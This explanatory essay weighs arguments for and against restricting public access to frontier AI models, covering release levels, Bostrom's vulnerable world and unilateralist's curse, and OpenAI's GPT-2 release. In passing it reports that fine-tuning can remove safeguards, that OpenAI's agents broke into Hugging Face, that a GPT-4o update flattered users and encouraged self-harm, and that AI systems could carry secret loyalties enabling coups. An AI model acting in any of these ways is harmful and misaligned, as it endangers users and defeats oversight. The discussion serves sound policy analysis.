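# Restricting Public Access to Frontier AI: The Case for and against Few Hands

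## What can be withheld, from whom and by whom

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The companies that build these models, and the governments with power over those companies, can limit public access in several ways. They can restrict a model to the company's own staff, admit only approved users, or let anyone use it through a website while keeping the model on company servers. People who favour such limits fear that if everyone had a sufficiently capable model, a few people would use it to do enormous damage. Opponents are more afraid of the small group that would control the model, and point out that nobody chose them. The dispute also covers the computing power and data that go into a model, and who gets to check on its makers.

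### What goes into a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple units joined by connections. A model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these numbers in response to the model's mistakes. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. The weights are stored as files, and those of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, fit on one external hard drive. The download was about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

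Training data are the texts, images and recordings used to set a model's weights, usually billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. Developers clean the data before training and sometimes remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The heaviest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model takes far less compute, but a model of K3's size still needs much more than a home computer has.

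Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and these refusals are built into the weights. Outside the model, software screens what users type and what the model returns, and staff look for suspicious accounts. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the filters. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work because it requires fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make removing them more laborious.

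### From secret use to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the common division into open and closed models with six levels, from systems whose existence is secret to systems with every component public. Her levels distinguish several kinds of hosted access, meaning use of a model on its developer's servers. In a dispute about who gets access at all, those distinctions matter less than whether the developer picks the users, a choice she treats as gating. Adjusting her levels to reflect this gives the following range.

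| Form of release | What an outsider can use | Inspect | Alter | Keep | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret internal use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| Vetted access | The hosted model, after approval | Mostly inputs and outputs | Only what the developer offers | Outputs | Any user's access, at any time |
| General hosted access | The hosted model, within its rules | Inputs and outputs | Only what the developer offers | Outputs | Any user's access, or the model itself |
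| Open weights | The model, given enough hardware | The weights | Anything in the model | The model | Nothing already downloaded |
| Fully open | The model, given enough hardware | Weights, data and code | Anything, including the training process | All of it | Nothing already downloaded |

A model withheld from the public is usually still in use inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it does work such as writing code or running experiments. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems don't produce the user complaints, press coverage and tests by rivals that tell outsiders about public products, and regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves that these systems exist.

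Vetted access is hosted access for users whom the developer or a government has approved. It lets the developer set rules, watch what users do and cut them off, an arrangement that Toby Shevlane named "structured access". These controls depend on keeping the weights on the server. In 2023 Meta gave academic researchers and others, case by case, access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. A week later the weights were on a public file-sharing network, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) recount in *Democratising AI*. Vetting the people who receive a file is a much weaker control than vetting the people who send requests to a server. Some developers use vetted access as one stage of a release, admitting more users as they learn how people use the model. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on such staged release because its last step cannot be undone.

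With general hosted access, anybody may sign up, free or for a fee. In July 2026 the American company Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 this way, and its competitor OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol. Users work through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. The developer can change or withdraw the model overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

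Users keep the answers they receive from a model, and a rival developer can use those answers to train its own. This is called distillation, and it means that a developer selling access to its model is also selling small amounts of training data.

People with general access to a model can still be denied a capability they need. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

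An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Many people call such models "open source", though most come without the data and code that the phrase implies. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai itself helped to write. The developer also cannot see what people do with an open model or make them install a correction. OpenAI could not have carried out a reversal like GPT-4o's with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

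Two weaker controls remain. Hosting platforms can remove a model from their pages, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. Developers can also set conditions through a licence. Kimi K3's licence allows downloading and fine-tuning but requires a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that resell the model as a service. Such terms influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they will not deter criminals.

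Fully open models come with their training data and code as well as their weights. A current example is Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) publish the weights, data, code and training recipes, along with a charter of the values that guided training. Outsiders can therefore trace what went into the model and, with enough compute, try to rebuild it. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are increasingly rare and less capable than their open-weight peers. Even with Apertus, users are asked to accept a use policy before downloading the final models.

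### Compute, data and oversight

People are fighting over access to computing power as well as to finished models. Someone may have published weights but no hardware that can run them, or have plenty of money and find no chips for sale. Rules about compute affect who can build and run models, whatever developers decide about release, and they can widen or narrow that group. Seger and colleagues list grants of computing time among the ways to let more people take part in AI development, and observe that limits on compute can stop malicious actors from building or modifying large models. Solaiman attributes the lead of the big technology companies to their data, commercial reach and computing infrastructure.

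Withholding data can mean keeping them from people or keeping them out of a model. When a developer keeps its training data private, others can't see what the model learned from or use the data to train their own. The developer's reasons may include privacy, copyright, competition or fear of misuse. A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, and may then publish the model while still withholding that knowledge.

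Developers that release their models' weights may still disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. New criteria and new companies in the sample may explain part of the drop, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effects.

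Oversight means being able to see what a developer is doing and having some say in it, and it does not depend on public use. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, but hardly any of them could look inside one. Even professional evaluators mostly get what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as black-box access: they can send queries and read the answers, but not examine the weights or the computations in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access. The lowest gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information, and the highest gives them white-box access, which includes the model's internals, and comprehensive information. A government inspector could have the highest level of access to a model that the public is not allowed to use. An argument for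 keeping a model from the public therefore does not justify keeping inspectors out, though companies may find it convenient to treat the two as the same.

### Who does the withholding

A company can withhold a model because it holds the weights and owns or rents the servers. It needs no law to do so, and it can quickly reverse its decision. It may exclude the general public, its competitors, customers in certain countries or outside researchers, and each exclusion harms different people.

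A government can bind every company under its jurisdiction, including those that would rather share. It can also act against foreign suppliers. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese firms whose distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property and adding them to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. American Action Forum writes that listing a Chinese laboratory would effectively stop Americans from accessing its technology without a licence. ComplexDiscovery gives a narrower reading that seems more accurate, in which a listing mainly restricts exports to the laboratory, while sanctions could bar Americans from dealing with it. Neither measure would remove weights already on American computers.

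Companies and governments can also act together. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary programme in which developers may give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order explicitly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, so the company still decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead proposes graded access that regulators would administer in place of developers. Who decides affects what people can do if they are denied access. If a company refuses them, they can mostly only try another supplier. Voters and courts can in principle challenge a government's order, but under a joint arrangement it may be unclear whom to challenge.

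### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Both camps appeal to democracy, but they often mean different things by it. Seger and colleagues found four meanings. Democratising use means making AI tools easy for many people to obtain and operate. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build them, as when more than 1,000 volunteers made the language model BLOOM. Democratising profits means spreading the money, for example through taxes or a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large earnings. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

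A single policy can widen one of these and narrow another. Seger and colleagues mention AI tools for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit from running these tools, and someone could use them to design new toxins. If a representative assembly of citizens heard from experts and decided that only licensed researchers may use such a tool, more people would have a say in governance but fewer would have access to the tool.

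A single company can also decide to release a model. Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended the open release of its model by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling so powerful a technology. Seger and colleagues remark that he did not address who should make that sort of decision, which his company had made alone. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open release also settles the matter for any assembly that might have preferred to withhold them.

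Seger and colleagues rank governance above the rest because wide use or development is desirable only if the people affected want it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) takes this further by proposing milestones for organisations that want their decisions to have more legitimacy. The ranking is persuasive up to a point, but it supports a restriction only where somebody has consulted the public. A company that limits access on its own judgement, however prudent, narrows use without giving the public more say in governance.

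### Four questions for any restriction

Whether a restriction is justified depends on the particular model, dataset or stock of chips, and on the answers to four questions about it, so general principles cannot settle the matter.

1. How much harm would wide access add? The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible.
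2. How much of that harm does the restriction prevent? The answer depends on leaks, on other suppliers, and on the open-weight lag, which is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and its appearing in an open-weight one. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year in early 2026. A restriction may only buy time, and the time is worth something only if people use it to prepare.
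3. How could the few holders fail or abuse their position? They may lose the weights to thieves, make mistakes that no outsider is able to catch, or favour themselves. The extreme case is concentration of power, a state of affairs in which few people or bodies control a capability and others cannot check them.
4. What does everyone else lose? The losses may include useful work, independent research, cheaper alternatives, the means to defend a network under attack, and a voice in decisions that affect them.

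## The general arguments for few hands and for many

Much of the general case for few hands comes from philosophers who were writing about bombs, viruses and scientific secrets. Their arguments concern people who want to cause mass harm, well-meaning people who misjudge a release, and irreversible releases. Supporters of many hands answer with arguments about power, defence, competition and evidence. Both sides rely heavily on events that have not happened.

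### When mass harm becomes cheap

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), regards this as luck. He imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. Some people who learned it would destroy cities, whether out of hatred or curiosity or for ransom.

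Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. A very small share of people would cause mass harm if they had cheap means of doing so.
2. A sufficiently capable model could supply those means, for example by guiding an amateur through the making of a pathogen.
3. The police cannot reliably stop such people in advance, and punishment does not deter them.
4. If billions of people can use the model without supervision, some of these people will be among them.
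5. Therefore only people whom somebody has checked should have free use of it.

Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion. At a rate of one in a million, 1,000 users chosen at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of including such a person, even before any vetting.

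Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers all technology. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crime, the world has limited ability to govern states, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

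The danger of wide access depends on both how easily people can cause harm and how much harm they can cause. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that kills billions in that time, civilisation probably would not last long. The argument for few hands is therefore much stronger for a model that helps five people start a pandemic than for one that helps thousands of people commit fraud.

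Bostrom calls censorship of information "at best a stopgap measure", because others can make the same discovery independently. He thinks general protection would require constant surveillance of everyone and global governance able to overrule states, though he grants that a tyrant could use both. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to anybody. This resembles hosted access to AI, where a company runs the model for its customers.

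Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people who can use a dangerous model would probably do little good, but cutting it from billions to thousands might help.

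The economist Robin Hanson disputes the second premise. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He adds the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", since reasoning from unlikely extremes may produce poor policies for ordinary conditions. This is a good objection to restricting models in general, but it is less convincing against restricting a particular model that has performed well in tests of dangerous skills, because a record of past attacks would not show a sudden change in what attackers can do.

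Bostrom's classification also includes dangers that keeping a technology away from the public would not remove. These come from a few powerful actors with strong incentives to do something destructive, such as striking first in a nuclear crisis. He mentions a race to build superintelligent machines, in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

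### Releases that nobody can undo

Even someone who doubts that a given model is dangerous may want to wait before publishing its weights. A release is permanent, and people may discover a dangerous capability only afterwards. On this argument, developers who are unsure of the risk should hold off, since they can still publish later.

The value of that option depends on what people learn while they wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring 100 units of benefit over its lifetime but has a 5% chance of a hidden danger that would do 1,000 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 100 − 50 = 50 on average. Waiting a year loses 20 units of the benefit. If tests during that year are certain to reveal the danger, the developer publishes in 95% of cases, gaining 80, and otherwise keeps the model back, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. If the tests are useless, waiting is worth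 only 80 − 50 = 30. With these numbers, waiting is better than publishing now only if the tests have more than about a 43% chance of catching the danger.

Delay also does harm that nobody can undo. Bostrom uses the phrase "bleeding world hypothesis" for the possibility that the world loses a great deal while technology is delayed, for instance because people are dying of ageing or suffering in ways that better technology could prevent. The option to publish later benefits the public only if the holder will use it, and a company that earns more from a closed model has a reason to keep judging the evidence insufficient. The wait may also end without the company's consent, since open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones.

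### The most optimistic person decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought over from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and did not, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose that several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and that each makes an imperfect estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the step is taken. Harmful steps will then happen too often, even if every actor wants what is best for everyone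 and the errors lean neither way on average.

Let *p* be the probability that one actor wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial, and let *n* be the number of actors able to make the release. Each refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance that at least one of five actors makes the harmful release is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. The chance rises to 18.2% with twenty actors and 63.4% with a hundred, even though each actor is just as careful.

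The value of *p* depends on how bad the release would be relative to how much people's estimates vary. Bostrom and colleagues assume that estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor has a 16% chance of judging it positive, and the chance that at least one of five actors does so is 58%. If the true value is −3, the chance for five actors is under 1%. The curse therefore produces many moderately bad releases but few terrible ones, unless people disagree widely about how bad the release would be.

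People are likely to disagree widely about a new technology. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. He argues that institutions already control the curse in most of life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He sees more reason for concern where society has no such checks, and names future AI as an under-regulated new technology with a risk of extreme harm.

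The formula assumes that actors err independently, but AI developers do not, because they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and run many of the same tests. If all hundred actors always reached the same verdict, they would in effect be one actor, and the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 1%. If they formed ten independent groups whose members always agreed, it would be 9.6%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make second opinions less useful. And if the developers share a commercial reason for optimism, *p* is higher, and even a single company may be likely to get the decision wrong.

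The curse can also be countered without reducing the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. The actors could pool their information, or demand a more favourable estimate before acting. With the bell-curve errors described above, and a prior belief that good and bad initiatives are equally likely, four actors should each go ahead only if their estimate of the value exceeds 1. This cuts the chance of a wrongful release at a true value of −1 from about 50% to about 9%. However, all four would miss an initiative with a true value of +1 about 6% of the time, compared with almost never before.

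Actors could also defer to a common decision. If five actors with a *p* of 1% let one of them decide for all, the chance of error falls from 4.9% to 1%. If they take a majority vote and their errors are independent, it falls to about 0.001%. Leaving the decision to one actor removes the curse but leaves that actor's own chance of error, which the vote reduces. For AI, the argument therefore supports joint decisions about release more strongly than it supports a single company deciding alone.

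It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that three actors could carry out. Two of the three favour it, but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They concede that a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable. Critics reply that ordinary voters lack the competence to judge such questions. A wider vote also faces a practical obstacle. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), notes that outsiders cannot properly judge whether to publish the details of a dangerous virus without seeing them, and by then the experts have disclosed them.

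### Blocking something good

The curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can prevent something. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

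The formula is the same, with *p* now the chance that one actor wrongly objects. Suppose that hospitals may use a medical model only if the developer and four public agencies all approve, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing by mistake. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A sole supplier can also block a useful service for everyone by mistake. If three independent suppliers each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing the same service, the chance that all three refuse is 0.1%. More suppliers make wrongful releases more likely and wrongful refusals less likely, so the choice between few and many hands depends on which mistake would be worse.

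*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends people who act alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, whom most authorities of their time would have stopped. It argues that people who act alone already face punishment, loss of funding and peer pressure, so a general rule of deference would obstruct progress further. It also argues that those who want to prevent something should show the specific harm it would do.

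Bostrom and colleagues accept part of this. They admit that the world might not have been better off if everyone in history had followed their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, while the people most likely to favour it, such as the American public, had no access and so had no say. In the working paper they warn that conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful, and compare this to a cartel of mafia bosses that survives because no member defects. Applied to AI, the warning implies that a rule against acting alone should not silence employees who know something about their company's model that outsiders do not.

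### What the holders could do

The most serious objection to few hands is that the holders themselves could use AI to seize power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider future systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. As they explain in a forum summary of the same title, even a dictator today needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a ruler would no longer need their consent, so whoever controlled the systems could take power with very little support.

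Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three ways AI could help people seize power. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that inspectors would find hard to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup requires. The paper considers the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and does not treat established democracies as safe.

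This argument weakens the assumption that approved users are safe. Vetting offers no protection against those who control it, whether they are a company's leaders or a government. A coup might also be hard to reverse. Bostrom similarly worries that a world government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better alternative. Waiting before release therefore isn't necessarily the cautious choice, since the holders may use that time to secure their position.

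A supporter of few hands can reply that Davidson and colleagues do not propose giving the systems to everyone. They want rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, frontier systems shared among several stakeholders, and governments that buy critical AI from several independent providers. A parliament, courts and competing companies could check one another without the public having the same capabilities. Publishing the weights would also leave much of the imbalance in place, because an organisation with large data centres can run far more copies of a model than a citizen can. The coup argument is therefore a much stronger case against a single unsupervised holder than for open weights.

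### More defenders and more suppliers

Wide access also helps people who want to prevent harm. Bostrom, in a note on secret research, reports the view that openness lets more people work on countermeasures. For example, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July 2026 attack. An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can also examine it for weaknesses and doesn't have to send confidential data to the developer.

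How much this helps depends on whether defenders can act faster than attackers. Once a company has fixed a software flaw, it can distribute the repair to millions of computers in days. A new virus may spread long before a vaccine is ready, and publishing a model that can design both would not close that gap. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they counter. Giving approved defenders early access follows this advice only if the defenders who will need it have been approved, and nobody can list in advance every hospital, small company or volunteer programmer that an attacker might target.

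The economic argument is that people who depend on a handful of suppliers must accept their prices, rules and mistakes. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers and small firms rent the tools they work with from a few companies. To show what people do with models they can alter, it counts over 38,000 modified versions of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show that people experiment a great deal, but they are weak evidence of the value of that work, since a modified version may have no users.

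Open weights may not create enough competition to support this argument. AI Frontiers accepts that frontier models require immense capital, that perhaps only companies with other lucrative businesses will give them away, and that even those companies may stop. Most firms may also do well enough with open models slightly behind the frontier. What they need from the best model, and how long they would have to go without it, will vary by industry.

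More competition between developers can also make them less careful. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he thought openness about code and science could make the race so close that no developer could win it while using safety methods that cause delay. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and goals, which a company can practise without publishing its weights.

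### Defences in many places

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to the strategy of keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands, which they call nonproliferation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their main approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm no matter who has the technology. They also warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make matters worse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the institute, gives the central reason for preferring resilience: it spreads defences across society, while nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint.

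AI Frontiers gives examples of possible defences. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can repair vulnerable software, and companies that make DNA can refuse dangerous orders. These defences work whether an attacker uses a stolen model, a foreign model or no AI at all.

In a hypothetical example, a restriction that stops 90% of attacks lets 10% through until somebody leaks the weights, and then it lets all of them through. Four independent defences that each stop half the attacks would let about 6% through, rising to only 12.5% if one of them failed. These figures assume the defences fail independently, but a clever attack may get past several of them for the same reason.

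Those defences are hard to build. In a blog post summarising Kapoor's position, Stephen Downes notes the main objection, that resilience takes action and money from far more people than nonproliferation does. A government can regulate five AI companies more easily than it can improve every hospital, water company and laboratory. The Knight essay concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and blames a sluggish American federal government and the ease of justifying measures against AI companies. It warns that policymakers who don't invest may be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions.

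Some critics also doubt that there will be enough time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum essay, argues that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it resembles earlier technologies. The essay nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because a country facing an unusually powerful technology must not slow down its own defences. Restriction and resilience are in any case compatible. A year of restricted access is most useful if hospitals and laboratories strengthen their defences during it, but it will do little good if they assume that the restriction has dealt with the danger.

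### How much evidence a restriction needs

Supporters of open models often argue that those who want a restriction should have to prove their case. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It adds that an estimate of risk should count for less when confidence in it is low, and should not justify a restriction when confidence falls below some minimum. The commentary compares AI with speech, groceries and electricity, which nobody would let a government restrict because of speculative risks.

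In support, it claimed that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and it cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found AI's effect on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders unclear. That was in August 2025, eleven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a restriction would now have to be judged on newer evidence, at least for cyber attacks.

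Requiring a minimum level of confidence before acting on a risk is a problem because evidence of the worst harms arrives last. A pandemic that began with a model's advice would settle the question, but too late. The confidence required should also depend on what is at stake. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence before banning a model that might help vandals, and to act on weaker evidence where millions could die. Anyone who does use a fixed threshold must also apply it to the case for many hands, which rests partly on the risk of an AI-enabled coup, and nobody has yet carried one out.

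AI Frontiers offers a way to obtain better evidence without a ban. Governments could require outside evaluations of frontier models before release and make developers document why they decided to publish. Developers would still make that decision, but others could debate it with more evidence than the developers' own claims.

### Putting the arguments together

The four questions for any restriction fit into one inequality. Let *D* be the expected harm that wide access would add (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability), *r* the share of it that the restriction prevents, *C* the harm that the holders' extra power adds, and *B* the benefits that everyone else loses. Wide access costs *D*. A restriction leaves (1 − *r*) × *D* of the harm in place and adds *C* and *B*. The restriction is better when its total cost is lower than *D*, which simplifies to

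*r* × *D* > *C* + *B*.

The following numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | r | D | C | B | r × D | C + B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 100 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 45 | Restriction |
| A rival publishes a similar model | 40% | 100 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 45 | Wide access |
| Nobody supervises the holders | 60% | 100 | 40 | 25 | 60 | 65 | Wide access |
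| Better defences halve the harm | 60% | 50 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 45 | Wide access |

In the second row, the model is as dangerous as at the start, but the restriction now prevents too little of the harm to justify its drawbacks. In the third, the restriction prevents as much harm as before, but the holders pose a greater danger. People can therefore agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to restrict it.

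The number of holders affects both sides of the inequality. Suppose the restriction prevents 60% of the harm if nobody leaks the weights and none if somebody does, and each holder independently has a 5% chance of leaking them. With five holders, the chance of no leak is 0.95^5, or 77%, which lowers *r* to about 46%, just above the 45% needed at the starting point. A sixth holder lowers it to 44%, making wide access the better option. But if the sixth holder is an inspector who keeps the others honest, *C* might fall from 20 to 18, and restriction would again be slightly better.

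Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and developers, who usually have the best information about *D* and *r*, have a commercial interest in the answer. A company that sells access to a closed model gains if the public believes open models are dangerous, and one that gives its model away gains from the opposite belief. The excluded public bears the loss *B* and much of the risk *C*, but usually has no part in estimating either.

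## Open-weight release decisions from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In 2019 OpenAI asked whether its new language model, GPT-2, was too dangerous to publish. When it next published a language model's weights, with gpt-oss in 2025, it asked how much danger the model would add to what anyone could already download. A model can fail the first test and pass the second, so the choice of question may decide whether it is released. The decisions made before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because they involved far weaker models than today's, but they explain where the second question came from.

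### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version instead and described this as an experiment.

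OpenAI worried that people could use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion weights, and it released them from smallest to largest in February, May, August and November. Larger models generally write better, so this order let OpenAI and its partners check for problems with one size before the next came out.

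Many researchers thought OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was unnecessary. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academics who study language processing, some of whom saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

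The delay produced research on how convincing GPT-2's text was. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate its credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since the public already had a version that was nearly as convincing. OpenAI was already judging a release by what it would add, although it compared the model only with its own previous release.

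The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low for the detector to be used alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and a detector judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

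OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method could not detect governments or skilled criminal groups. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models.

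By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs. They had never worked on language models before, and estimated that training cost about $50,000 in rented computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large language models to recognise machine-written text. Much as the unilateralist's curse predicts, a replica became public because one of the several groups able to publish chose to do so.

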